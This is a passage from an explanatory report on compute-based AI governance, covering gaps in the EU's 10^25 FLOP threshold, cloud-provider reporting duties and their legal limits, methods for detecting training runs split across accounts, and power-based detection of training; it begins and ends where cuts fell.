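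This gap may shrink as reasoning training grows. According to Epoch AI, its compute use was increasing about tenfold every three to five months, far faster than that of pre-training. Once reasoning training uses as much compute as pre-training, adding more will push models over the threshold. But Epoch AI warns that if reasoning training remains as efficient at larger scales, a developer could reach today's frontier capabilities with a fraction of the threshold compute.

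How a provider counts compute also matters, because in reinforcement learning most of it can go into generating attempts. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, some 500 times more than the roughly 10^11 FLOP used to train on that move. An estimate based only on training examples, like the 6ND shortcut, would miss nearly all of the compute used to choose moves, while an estimate based on hardware use would include it.

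### Distillation and synthetic data

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". For each position in a text, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the student to match these probabilities. Ordinary pre-training uses only the token that came next, so the student gets more information from each example and needs fewer examples.

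Distillation can greatly reduce training compute. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for about 3% of the training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar ways of reusing models can reduce compute by up to about tenfold. Distillation is also common. Meta used its largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, to train the smaller ones, and American companies have accused Chinese rivals of distilling their models without permission.

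The compute used to train the teacher does not count toward the student's total. If a capability would take 5 × 10^25 FLOP from scratch and distillation cuts that by a factor of ten, the student needs 5 × 10^24, or half the threshold. The teacher's provider has to notify the European Commission if the teacher is on the EU market, so the regulator may know of the larger model. It is less clear whether the Act covers a teacher that never leaves the company. The Act excludes models used only for research and development before release, but the Commission treats internal use as market release when it is essential to a product, and training other models might or might not qualify.

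A reasonable argument for excluding the teacher's training compute is that counting it in full would put any small model distilled from a very large one above 10^25 FLOP, however weak the small model was. Erben and colleagues add that nobody can reliably calculate how much of a teacher's training compute contributes to the student's abilities.

Synthetic data raises a similar problem, because a stronger model can write training text for a weaker one. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this text took about 25% as much compute as the pre-training budget, according to Epoch AI, which calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data only if the data is private, since a developer may be unable to tell public synthetic text from human writing. For a model with 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, generating private data on phi-4's scale would bring the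 total to about 1.06 × 10^25, above the threshold. The same model trained on public synthetic data would stay at 8.5 × 10^24, and its provider would have no duty to notify.

Providers may also struggle to apply the rule to private data, because a developer that buys text from another company's model cannot see how many operations were used to generate it. GPT-4o generated much of phi-4's training data, for example.

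### Computation at the time of use

A finished model can also perform better by using more compute for each answer, for example by working through a long chain of intermediate steps or by producing many answers and choosing the best. The EU does not count this compute toward its threshold because it is not used for training.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute for each answer can typically replace a hundredfold increase in training compute. In mathematics and coding, using even more compute per answer may replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase. By the first estimate, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 5 × 10^26.

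The cost limits who would do this. A developer pays for training once but for longer reasoning on every question, so a company serving millions of users has good reason to train a better model instead. A user with a few very valuable questions, such as how to break into a particular computer network, could pay for the extra computation much more easily.

DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known case of a model near the frontier but below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In the conference poster *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi puts its training compute at about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the threshold, and notes that it matched the reported performance of o1. This shows that a highly capable model could fall well below the threshold, but not how much of the performance came from computation at the time of use, because R1 had also gone through reinforcement learning. Both models are now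 old, but the threshold has not changed.

Software around a model also adds capability. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's o3 performed clearly better with search tools and the ability to run code than without them. An AI agent can call a model hundreds of times during one task, and its total computation may exceed what went into training. Caparelli Piochi would require providers to declare the maximum reasoning budget for each call and to test for dangerous capabilities at that maximum. This could work for models that a company runs on its own servers, but once a model's parameters are public, anyone can run it for longer than its developer tested.

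### The incentive to stop just short

The duties begin all at once at 10^25 FLOP, so a developer whose ideal run is slightly larger may do better by shrinking it. Let V(C) be the value of a model trained with compute C, after paying for the training. Let C* be the amount the developer would choose without regulation, T the threshold, and K the cost of the duties. Reducing the run to the threshold pays if

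V(C*) − V(T) < K

Suppose complying with the duties costs $5 million. A developer that would ideally use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP has to give up a sixth of its compute to stay at the 10^25 threshold. That might cost it $1 million, so it trains the smaller model. A developer planning to use 10^26 FLOP would have to give up nine-tenths. If that would cost it $200 million, it trains the larger model and complies. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that the threshold mainly influences developers who would otherwise train just above it. Leading companies whose training runs are many times larger than the threshold have little reason to shrink them.

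Heim and Koessler consider compute hard to circumvent because, with a given design and training method, using less of it generally produces a less capable and less risky model. This argument weakens when a developer can make up the lost capability with methods that the EU does not count, such as distillation or longer reasoning. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, argues that the threshold encourages providers to get models under it "without necessarily making those models less dangerous".

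The prediction that developers will deliberately stay below the threshold so far rests only on their incentives. Neither Pistillo and Villalobos nor Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), which makes a similar prediction, names a developer that has done so. Erben and colleagues found no evidence that hiding compute by combining models would become widespread. DeepSeek-R1 is a poor example because DeepSeek trained it before the EU duties took effect, and a developer aiming to stay just under the threshold would probably have used more compute. If developers were shrinking their training runs, many models should fall just below 10^25 FLOP and few just above it. That would be hard to check because developers rarely publish their training compute.

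Developers also have commercial reasons to use the same methods. Distilled models are cheaper to run, and efficient training saves money with or without a compute threshold. A model that falls below the threshold for these reasons leaves the same detection gap as one deliberately kept below it.

### A first filter or a measure of risk

Sara Hooker's criticism of compute thresholds goes beyond what the count leaves out. Regulators in medicine and aviation set thresholds on quantities with a well-established link to harm, such as a baby's birth weight. In its summary of her case, Cohere, the AI company whose research lab she led at the time, argues that compute has no such link to risk, which also depends on the training data, the safeguards and how people use the model. One of its examples is Llama-3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B, a model with more than 20 times as many parameters.

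That comparison is weaker than it looks, because training compute depends on the amount of data as well as the number of parameters. A small model trained on far more data can use as many operations as a large one. Cohere also had an interest in the outcome, as a developer that such rules might cover. Its broader point about risk is stronger. The revoked US executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained on biological sequence data, because a specialised model may be dangerous at a much smaller scale. The EU's Article 51 has no equivalent threshold and applies only to general-purpose models.

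Heim and Koessler defend the threshold only as a first filter and accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They would allow some precautions before a model is evaluated, provided regulators can lift any that prove unnecessary.

According to a recital in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the Act's thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. The evidence on reasoning training and distillation makes it doubtful that the 10^25 FLOP threshold meets this standard.

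Despite its criticisms, Epoch AI, like Heim and Koessler, would use compute to decide which models deserve scrutiny. It expects frontier capabilities to keep appearing first in the models with the most compute, but it worries that the computation regulators count may account for a shrinking share of what makes models capable.

If Epoch AI is right about where new capabilities appear, a compute threshold should catch the first model to have a dangerous capability but miss many later ones that reach it with less compute. If evaluating that first model shows that the capability is dangerous, the Commission can test smaller models for it and designate those that have it, even if they were trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

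## The RAND model: cloud providers that must report large training runs

The EU relies on developers to report their own training runs. A government could also require cloud providers to report large runs by their customers. This adds the provider as a third player in the inspection game, and it may have its own reasons not to examine its customers' runs closely.

Moon, Vedula and colleagues (2025) modeled oversight in which cloud providers must report large training runs in *Strategies and Detection Gaps in a Game-Theoretic Model of Compute Governance*, a RAND report. According to RAND's summary, the main findings are that a reporting duty based only on FLOP may leave some training undetected and that many capable future models will be hard to detect. The size of these gaps in practice depends on what providers can observe and whether they gain anything by looking.

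### Regulator, provider and customer

The idea of using cloud providers this way comes from rules that require banks to verify their customers' identities and report suspicious transactions. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, recommended a similar scheme for companies that rent out AI hardware.

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule to implement the part of Executive Order 14110 on foreign customers. Cloud providers would have had to report a foreign customer's training run if the resulting large model could assist malicious cyber activity. They would have had fifteen days to file, according to ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud?*, and the report would have included the run's compute, expected start and end dates, and how the customer protected the model's parameters. Foreign resellers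 of the providers' services would have had to report in the same way.

In December 2026, nearly two years after the order was revoked, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was still pressing the US government to require cloud providers to screen customers who develop AI and to report questionable behaviour, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers amid rising security fears* (2026).

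*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes a more ambitious scheme that would also cover domestic customers. A developer would tell its provider what it was using the hardware for, such as training several small models rather than one large one. The provider would compare this with the developer's actual usage and refer suspicious cases to the regulator. The provider could also refuse to supply a very large amount of compute until the developer proved that it had notified the government.

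This arrangement would let a regulator deal with a few cloud providers instead of all their customers, and most customer information would stay with the providers. But the regulator would depend on the providers' diligence, so Heim and colleagues propose that the regulator spot-check providers and perhaps license them.

### What a provider can see without reading customer data

To bill a customer, a provider needs to know which chips the customer rented and for how long. It also monitors power and network traffic to keep its equipment running. Heim and colleagues assess how much of this information providers already collect and how easily a customer could falsify it.

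| Information | Do providers have it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name, address, payment details and IP addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Type and number of chips, and hours rented | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, but training would probably slow down |
| Activity of individual chips and their memory | Some do | Partly, but training would probably slow down |
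| Code, training data and settings | No | Providers normally cannot inspect it |

Rental records are the hardest to falsify, and they put an upper limit on training compute. If a customer rents 5,000 H100s for 60 days, the chips can perform at most 2.6 × 10^25 operations at 10^15 FLOP/s each, so the customer cannot have trained a model above the American threshold of 10^26 on this hardware alone. The customer may have crossed the EU's threshold of 10^25, because the total would be just over that at 40% utilisation.

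The upper limit does not show whether the customer trained one large model, trained several small ones, or ran a finished model for its users. More detailed technical data can help distinguish these uses. When Heim and colleagues wrote, they expected a frontier training run to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between the chips and little traffic to the internet. Their interviews with six cloud providers suggested that companies often already collect this kind of data to improve their services.

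These signs may have become less reliable since then, because generating attempts for reinforcement learning probably looks more like running a finished model than like pre-training. Heim and colleagues anticipated that changes in algorithms and hardware would force providers to keep updating their methods.

Mistakenly reporting an innocent customer is also harmful. Researchers have built classifiers that tell AI workloads apart with 95% accuracy, but Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high. Suppose a provider examines 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 are reportable, and its classifier is wrong 5% of the time. The provider would flag nine or ten of the reportable jobs and about 50 permitted ones. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that providers ask customers to declare what they are doing, and investigate uncertain cases further.

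Some facts that matter to a regulator are only in the code or data, such as whether a developer trained on biological sequences or ran a particular safety test. Confidential computing may offer a way to check them. It uses hardware that keeps even the cloud provider from reading a customer's work but can produce proof of chosen facts about it. A customer could prove that it ran a test without revealing the model. Heim and colleagues cautioned that nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use. Until someone does, confidential computing mainly makes it harder for providers to see what their customers are doing.

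### Legal limits on looking further

American law treats usage records differently from the contents of a customer's files. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, examines how the Constitution would apply to a duty on cloud providers.

The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches where a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that people have no such expectation for the phone numbers they dial, because callers give those numbers to the phone company, which records them for its own business purposes. Lu reasons that courts would probably treat records of rented chips and hours the same way. They are more likely to protect encrypted files, since the customer has taken steps to keep the contents private. Courts have not settled the question for cloud data, and the legal scholar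 Orin Kerr has argued that encryption cannot create a reasonable expectation of privacy.

The Fourth Amendment restricts a private company's search of its customers' files only if the company is acting on the government's behalf. Lu compares cloud monitoring with the law on child sexual abuse material, which requires online platforms to report what they find but not to search for it. In *United States v. Miller*, a federal appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned files voluntarily. A law ordering cloud providers to inspect training data would be harder to defend, because they are not publicly known to do this now and would struggle to show a business reason for starting.

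The First Amendment limits what the government can force a provider to say. Courts usually accept a duty to disclose plain facts, so a requirement to report the date and compute of a training run would probably be upheld. The 2024 draft rule also depended on whether a model could assist malicious cyber activity. Lu expects that courts might apply a stricter test if providers had to judge that themselves, because the judgment is partly a matter of opinion.

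Lu also argues that forcing a provider to write software that defeats its own encryption would be unconstitutional compelled speech. This claim is less certain. The same argument came up in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to help unlock an iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the court ruled on it. Several commentators think that purely functional code does not count as speech in this sense.

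Providers' own promises and technology are a more immediate obstacle. Amazon and Microsoft promise cloud customers not to look at their content except in narrow circumstances, such as a binding legal order. Both also let customers keep their own encryption keys, so a provider that receives a valid order may have nothing readable to hand over.

Other countries' privacy laws also make it harder for a provider to report on foreign customers. The EU's data protection law restricts data about companies much less than data about individuals, which helps because few individuals train frontier models. But the European Court of Justice has twice overturned agreements for transferring personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that when a customer is based in an allied country, the provider could instead report to that country's government, which would share some of the information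 with the US.

Compute totals are thus among the easiest things for a government to demand lawfully. Lu acknowledges that policymakers face a trade-off, since the information easiest to measure may not be the most closely related to risk. Limiting the reporting duty to FLOP avoids most of these legal problems but leads to the gap that Moon and colleagues found.

### When checking pays for the provider

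A provider that can check its customers may still prefer not to. The following example is illustrative and does not come from the RAND model.

Suppose a cloud provider is deciding whether to examine a large customer's work. The check costs $1 million. The provider also expects to lose $4 million in business, because some customers will move to a rival that asks fewer questions. If it skips the check, it may miss a reportable run and have to pay a fine of $20 million. Let e be the provider's exposure, meaning the probability that it misses a run and the regulator finds out. With amounts in millions of dollars, checking pays if

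20e > 1 + 4

so the exposure must be above 25%.

That is a high figure, because the provider pays a fine only if the customer has a reportable run and the regulator discovers that the provider missed it. If one in ten large customers hides a run and the regulator discovers half of these cases, the chance of a fine is only 5%. The expected fine is then $1 million, and the provider saves $4 million on average by not checking. The fine would have to exceed $100 million to make checking worthwhile.

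The required exposure of 25% also assumes that a check always finds the run. If checks find only 80% of runs, the provider avoids fewer fines by checking, and the required exposure rises to about 31%.

Most of the provider's cost in this example is lost business, so making checks cheaper would help only a little. Even if checks were free, the provider would gain from them only if exposure were above 20%. A rule that applied to every provider could help more, since customers would have less to gain by moving. If expected lost business fell from $4 million to $1 million, checking would pay at any exposure above 10%. This may be one reason for Microsoft to support a legal duty to screen customers, since its competitors would have to do the same.

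Heim and colleagues warn that if one country acts alone, customers and cloud companies may also move to countries with weaker rules. They suggest making access to advanced chips conditional on joining the oversight scheme, though they acknowledge this could harm the American chip industry.

The wording of the reporting duty may matter as much as the fine. According to Lu, the 2024 draft rule covered training runs that a provider knew about and did not require it to search for others. Omitting a search requirement would have helped keep the provider from becoming a government agent under the Fourth Amendment. But a provider that never checks may have nothing to report and face no fine. In the example, the $20 million fine then falls to zero, so the provider never gains by checking, however likely the regulator is to discover the run.

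A government could reduce this problem by requiring providers to calculate each large customer's maximum compute from billing records. Providers already hold these records, which the Fourth Amendment probably does not protect. A provider could then no longer claim not to know that a customer had enough compute for a reportable run, though it might still not know whether the customer had carried one out.

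Some providers have a much stronger reason not to report a training run because they profit from the AI model being trained. Google trains models in its own data centers, and when Heim and colleagues wrote, OpenAI had close financial ties to Microsoft, and Anthropic to Amazon. Suppose reporting a partner's run would delay a product and cost the provider $50 million. A $20 million fine would not make reporting worthwhile, even if the regulator were certain to discover the unreported run.

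Heim and colleagues recommend extra outside scrutiny of such partnerships, along with rules that keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers. They would also apply the duties to companies that use their own hardware, so that a developer could not avoid oversight by classifying its training as internal use.

### Runs below the reporting threshold

If providers have no duty to report runs below the threshold, they pay no fine for missing one. The provider in the example would still spend $5 million on a check and gain nothing from it.

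This also allows compute structuring, in which a customer splits a run across several providers, none of which has a reason to ask what the customer is doing elsewhere. Heim and colleagues propose that providers record the speed of the hardware a customer rents as well as the total number of operations. Providers could then notice a customer with enough chips to complete a reportable run in a few months, even if it left before reaching the threshold.

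*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) also recommends looking at compute use below the threshold, partly to find customers who split their work this way. Seferis and Fist have developed a method for detecting such splitting. Providers would probably use it only if they were legally required or paid to, since they bear the cost while the public gets most of the benefit.

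Linking the parts of a divided run would still not reveal a capable model whose total compute is below the threshold. Such models will probably become more common as training gets more efficient. Sytsma (2026) adds in another RAND study, *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, that as the cost of reproducing a capability falls, more people and organisations find it worth acquiring. A run that once required an exceptionally large cluster gradually becomes hard for a cloud provider to distinguish from the work of many ordinary customers.

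Lowering the threshold would make some of these runs reportable again, but providers would have to check many more customers. They would also raise more false alarms, because a larger share of the jobs they examined would be harmless.

If the threshold is only a first filter, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also recommends, cloud providers could apply it using their billing records. The regulator could then ask the developer for evidence that providers cannot see, such as safety test results.

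## A screening method for training runs split across cloud accounts

Detecting compute structuring requires adding up jobs that each look ordinary to the provider running them. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to do this, mostly with records that providers already keep. They conclude that it would probably work in practice, but it needs providers to cooperate in ways that they mostly do not yet.

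### The comparison with bank deposits

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Some people make several smaller deposits to avoid the report. Bankers call this structuring, and it is illegal in itself. According to FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of a manual for US bank examiners, the legal definition covers transactions of any amount, at any number of banks and on any number of days, if the purpose is to avoid the report.

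Banks add up far fewer transactions than this definition might suggest. The US federal regulation *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* (eCFR) requires a bank to treat several transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. The total includes transactions at all of the bank's branches but not at other banks. The Treasury introduced this duty in 1987 to counter structuring, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Banks must also report transactions that look like deliberate structuring, and these can span more than one day.

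Seferis and Fist propose adding up jobs at every major provider over a year or more, which is far more ambitious than tracking cash deposits. But far fewer customers rent thousands of AI chips than deposit cash, which should make them easier to track.

A suspicious total is not proof in either case. The FFIEC warns that a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and again on Wednesday may have done nothing wrong, so the bank should look into the account's history. A developer that trains several unrelated models will also produce a series of medium-sized jobs, so the most serious label in Seferis and Fist's method is "to-be-inspected".

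### Three kinds of compute structuring

Seferis and Fist consider three kinds of compute structuring:

- **Sequential jobs:** the developer trains the model in stages, and each job continues from the partly trained model that the previous one produced.
- **Parallel jobs:** several accounts train copies of the model at the same time and periodically share their updates.
- **Disguised jobs:** the developer makes training look like other work, such as running a finished model or simulating the weather.

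Heim and colleagues regard sequential jobs as the easiest and cheapest way to split a run across accounts, because the training itself hardly changes. They suggest that the chip time wasted on disguising a run could deter developers when the run costs tens of millions of dollars.

The American state laws set their threshold for the model as a whole, so splitting a run makes a violation harder to detect but does not release the developer from its duties.

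Heim and colleagues also thought a well-placed threshold could discourage splitting. If the threshold is just above the compute used for current models and the next generation needs ten times as much, a developer would have to find more than ten large providers to keep each part below it. This argument is good when the run is very large, but two providers would be enough to keep each part of a 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP run below 10^26.

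### What the method assumes

The method rests on five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of a frontier model.
2. Providers can record each job's hardware, duration, network traffic and energy use without reading the customer's code or data.
3. Providers verify who their customers are.
4. Providers report large jobs and their owners to each other or to a central body, using identifiers instead of names.
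5. The developer wants to finish training within about 18 months. Frontier runs typically took about 100 days when Seferis and Fist wrote.

The shared reports are the largest missing piece. Seferis and Fist say that these reports exist only in part and that the main obstacle is political, because the United States, the EU and China would have to coordinate. They hope that providers might share information voluntarily in the meantime, which seems optimistic because a provider could lose business by doing so. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) judged that work on customer verification and job monitoring was moving too slowly to keep up with the risk of structuring.

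The 18-month limit matters because Seferis and Fist aim to slow secret training rather than make it impossible. They count the method as a success if it forces a developer to take three years or more, by which time the most advanced models will be much better.

A developer willing to wait may not need to split its run. If training efficiency triples every year, a model that once took 10^26 FLOP would take about 3.7 × 10^24 after three years, and the developer could lawfully train it in a single run. The developer would remain behind the frontier but could still acquire a particular dangerous capability.

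### Sorting individual jobs

The method uses one algorithm to sort individual jobs and another to add them up.

To sort a job, the provider first identifies the customer and asks what the job is for. If the customer says it is training, the provider labels it "training" and stops there. Otherwise, it calculates three figures:

- the total number of operations the rented chips could perform during the job
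- their speed, in operations per second
- the bandwidth between machines, meaning how much data they can exchange per second

The provider then compares each figure with a limit.

| Limits the job reaches | Label |
| --- | --- |
| All three | Training |
| One or two | Potentially training |
| None | Non-training |

Seferis and Fist designed their method to flag too many jobs rather than too few. They argue that this prevents customers from disguising a training job, because customers can add fake activity but cannot remove the operations, speed and bandwidth that training needs. The argument is convincing for total operations, since the provider calculates them from rental records.

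But training is hard to disguise under this sorting only because the labels are so broad. A company that runs a popular chatbot on thousands of closely connected chips would also reach all three limits, so the provider would label its work "training". Someone would still have to find out which large jobs are training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, warn that the defence against structuring fails if customers can hide training from the provider whose chips they use.

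### Why the screen starts at 10^24

Seferis and Fist suggest a sorting limit of 10^24 total operations, a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold in the revoked US executive order. The limit has to be this low because the method discards "non-training" jobs before it adds anything up, so with a limit of 10^26 it could discard every part of a split run. A developer would have to split a 10^26-operation run into more than 100 parts to keep each one below 10^24, and those parts might still reach the limit for speed or bandwidth.

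The other two limits, on speed and bandwidth, are the same for single and combined jobs. Seferis and Fist reason that these quantities, unlike total operations, do not accumulate. That is true when jobs run one after another, but the speeds of parallel jobs add up, so a speed limit designed for a whole run may be too high to catch its parts.

They would set the speed limit low enough that a developer staying below it would need at least three to four years to train a frontier model. Performing 10^26 operations in three years takes an average speed of about 10^18 FLOP/s, or roughly 1,000 H100s at their peak. That is a hundredth of the speed at which the executive order required companies to report a computing cluster.

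### Adding up related jobs

The second algorithm examines one customer at a time:

1. It collects all the customer's running or booked jobs that might be training.
2. It adds up the operations of jobs that follow one another, for every time interval between the start of the earliest job and the end of the latest.
3. It does the same for jobs that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data.
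4. It adds up combinations of sequential and parallel jobs.
5. It compares each total with the legal threshold, and the average speed with the speed limit. If either figure is too high, the customer is "to-be-inspected". Otherwise the customer is "benign".

Suppose a developer divides a run into twelve consecutive jobs, each lasting 30 days and performing 9 × 10^24 operations. The table uses the American threshold and the speed limit of 10^18 FLOP/s calculated above.

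| Test | One job | All twelve jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting limit of 10^24 operations | 9 × 10^24: above, so the job stays in the sum | Not applicable |
| Legal threshold of 10^26 operations | 9 × 10^24: below | 1.08 × 10^26: above |
| Speed limit of 10^18 FLOP/s | 3.5 × 10^18: above | 3.5 × 10^18: above |

Each job is just below even the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but together the jobs exceed the American threshold. A provider that compared only single jobs with the legal thresholds would therefore have nothing to report.

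The two tests in the adding step flag the developer at very different times. If the developer books one month at a time, the total is still only 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP after eleven jobs, so it does not cross the threshold until the model is almost finished. The speed test flags the developer in the first month, while a regulator still has time to act, but it also flags every other customer with that much computing power, even one that needs it for only a week.

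The published algorithm also has a gap that providers would need to fix. It counts jobs that are running or booked, but not those that have ended. If the developer in the example books each job only after the previous one ends, the total never rises above 9 × 10^24. Providers could fix this by keeping finished jobs in the total for at least 18 months, using billing records they already have.

### False alarms and the number of inspections

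Seferis and Fist support their method by reasoning through each kind of structuring. They have not tested it on real cloud data, and they note that public datasets of cloud jobs do not represent frontier training. As a result, nobody has measured how many split runs the method would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

Seferis and Fist expect false alarms to be tolerable because only a few companies can pay for frontier training. But a sorting limit of 10^24 operations also affects many smaller customers, since about 390 H100s running at peak speed could reach it in a month. A limit of 10^23, a hundredth of the EU's threshold, would take only 39. They also expect regulators to adjust the limits as algorithms improve. If the American limit fell by two-thirds each year to keep pace, 130 H100s would be enough after one year and 43 after two.

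Most of these customers would only have their jobs recorded and added up, but the adding step also produces false alarms:

- The sorting step counts what the chips could do at peak speed. If the adding step uses the same figures, a customer whose chips run at 40% utilisation reaches a total of 10^26 after only 4 × 10^25 actual operations.
- The algorithm does not check whether sequential jobs belong to the same model. A laboratory that trains twelve unrelated models in a year could have the same total as the developer in the example.

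False alarms also weaken deterrence if the regulator cannot inspect every flagged customer. Suppose the method flags 500 customers and the regulator has time to inspect 50, chosen at random. Even if inspections always uncover split runs, a developer that has split a run faces only a 10% chance of detection. By the deterrence condition, the penalty would have to be more than nine times the developer's gain. If better sorting cut the list to 100 customers, the chance would rise to 50%, and a penalty slightly larger than the gain would be enough. Seferis and Fist prefer some unnecessary inspections to a missed training run, but if the number of inspectors is fixed, too many false alarms can cause inspectors to miss a run.

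Bank reporting shows how large such a system can become. Financial institutions filed about 167 million cash reports in the ten years to 2023, and GAO found that law enforcement agencies opened only about 5.4% of them through the main government database. Some agencies said large combined reports were unhelpful because they mixed unrelated people. Yet nearly all the agencies surveyed used cash reports and considered them important, so reports that investigators rarely open may still be useful.

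The $10,000 threshold has also stayed the same since 1972. GAO calculates that adjusting it for inflation would have raised it to about $72,880 by 2023 and cut the number of reports by at least 90%. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP would similarly catch more ordinary customers.

### Linking accounts to the same developer

The adding algorithm needs to know which accounts belong to the same customer. If the twelve jobs in the example were divided equally among three companies with no visible connection, each company's total would be 3.6 × 10^25, well below the American threshold. The speed test would still flag all three, but an inspector would see three medium-sized customers and might not realise they were working together.

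Heim and colleagues think split training runs are relatively easy to detect within one provider, which can see all of its own data centres, but much harder to detect across several. They suggest using the stricter checks that banks apply to risky customers, which try to establish who ultimately owns a company. These checks are expensive, but few customers rent enough hardware to need them. Heim and colleagues also warn that AI-generated identity documents could make verification harder.

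If providers replace developers' names with identifiers, they must all use the same identifier for the same developer, so someone has to match the real identities first. A central body could do this, but it would then know which companies were running large jobs and when. If providers exchanged the information directly, they could reveal commercial secrets to competitors and might violate antitrust law.

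*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) says that jobs are harder to classify when customers split work across accounts, providers or clusters. Seferis and Fist show how to do the calculations once someone knows which accounts belong together, but identifying those accounts may be harder.

### Parallel jobs that barely communicate

The algorithm adds parallel jobs together only if it detects enough data passing between them. In conventional training, copies of a model exchange updates after every step, and each update is about as large as the model itself. For a model with 500 billion parameters stored in two bytes each, that is one terabyte per step, or 100,000 terabytes per copy over 100,000 steps.

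Newer methods let the copies work alone for longer between exchanges, which can cut this traffic about 500-fold, to 200 terabytes in this example. Seferis and Fist argue that even a thousandfold reduction would leave enough traffic to detect, and that the exchanges would come at regular, recognisable intervals. They suggest setting the data limit a few orders of magnitude below the traffic of conventional training. The limit would have to be lower than the traffic of the method that exchanges the least data, so regulators would have to revise it as methods improved.

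Kryś and colleagues are less confident because they think developers could probably mask the pattern. INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. Heavy traffic between data centres is also becoming normal. OpenAI and Google have already used several sites to train GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5, so traffic alone would not distinguish a hidden run from an ordinary one.

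Seferis and Fist accept that their method fails if parallel jobs can train with almost no communication. A developer might, for example, train specialised parts of a model separately and combine them only at the end. The algorithm would then not add the jobs together, even if they all belonged to the same customer. Detection would be harder still if each part could be very small.

Seferis and Fist doubted that low-communication methods would work at the frontier, but their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. The experiments they cite trained models of up to a billion parameters on four servers with eight chips each. By 2025, Kryś and colleagues could cite models of around 10 billion parameters trained across several continents, though these did worse on benchmarks than other models of similar size.

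Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* concludes that such training is technically feasible at frontier scale and growing about 20-fold a year, but that decentralised developers are unlikely to gather a frontier amount of compute this decade. This is only partly reassuring, because a developer with enough money could rent the chips from large cloud providers and would need only the training method. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines the related problem of developers arranging their own hardware to avoid registration. No cloud provider would have records of those runs.

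If training with almost no communication becomes practical, Seferis and Fist think regulators may need chips that can prove what work they have done. They cite an estimate that building this into AI hardware would take two to four years, so regulators would have to start well before the screening method stopped working.

Even a perfect method for adding up jobs would miss the removal of safety training from published models, a danger that Seferis and Fist mention. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, others can do this with so little compute that it would not look like a frontier training run.

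## Power and hardware measurements that tell training from other work

Neither rental records nor the screening method for split runs can distinguish a large training run from the workload of a popular chatbot. The problem is harder when a developer owns its chips, because no cloud provider keeps records of the work. Researchers have therefore looked for physical signs of training that would be expensive for an operator to remove.

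### The rhythm of a training run

In conventional training, thousands of chips work in sync. Each computes on its own share of the data, then all of them exchange results before the next step begins. Computing takes much more power than exchanging results, so the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls with every step, often about once a second. Choukse and colleagues (2025), in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, describe these swings as a growing problem for clusters with tens of thousands of chips. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a large cluster's power draw may drop by 80% to 95% within a fraction of a second.

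Power use during inference, which means running a finished model for users, usually fluctuates without such a steady rhythm because requests arrive at irregular times and servers keep regrouping them.

There is evidence of the training rhythm at full scale. Mishra, Delaree and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift*, analysed grid sensor data from a 100-megawatt AI training site served by the American utility Dominion Energy. The site's current had clear components at 0.4 and 0.8 hertz (cycles per second), corresponding to a pattern that repeats every 2.5 seconds. The pattern changed every few days as the site's workload changed.

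Individual chips also show signs of training. Rahman and Tajdari reason that training uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same number of tokens, because inference skips the backward pass. An operator can spread this energy use over a longer period but cannot avoid it.

### Detecting training with a power meter

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a detector for a meter that an inspector owns and the operator cannot alter. They tested it on simulated data from facilities where one large job used 90% of the power that went to AI work, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The detector had five minutes of readings to tell whether the large job was training or inference.

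Looking for one fixed frequency does not work well, because the rhythm drifts. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so an overheating chip or a congested network slows the whole run. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a drifting signal:

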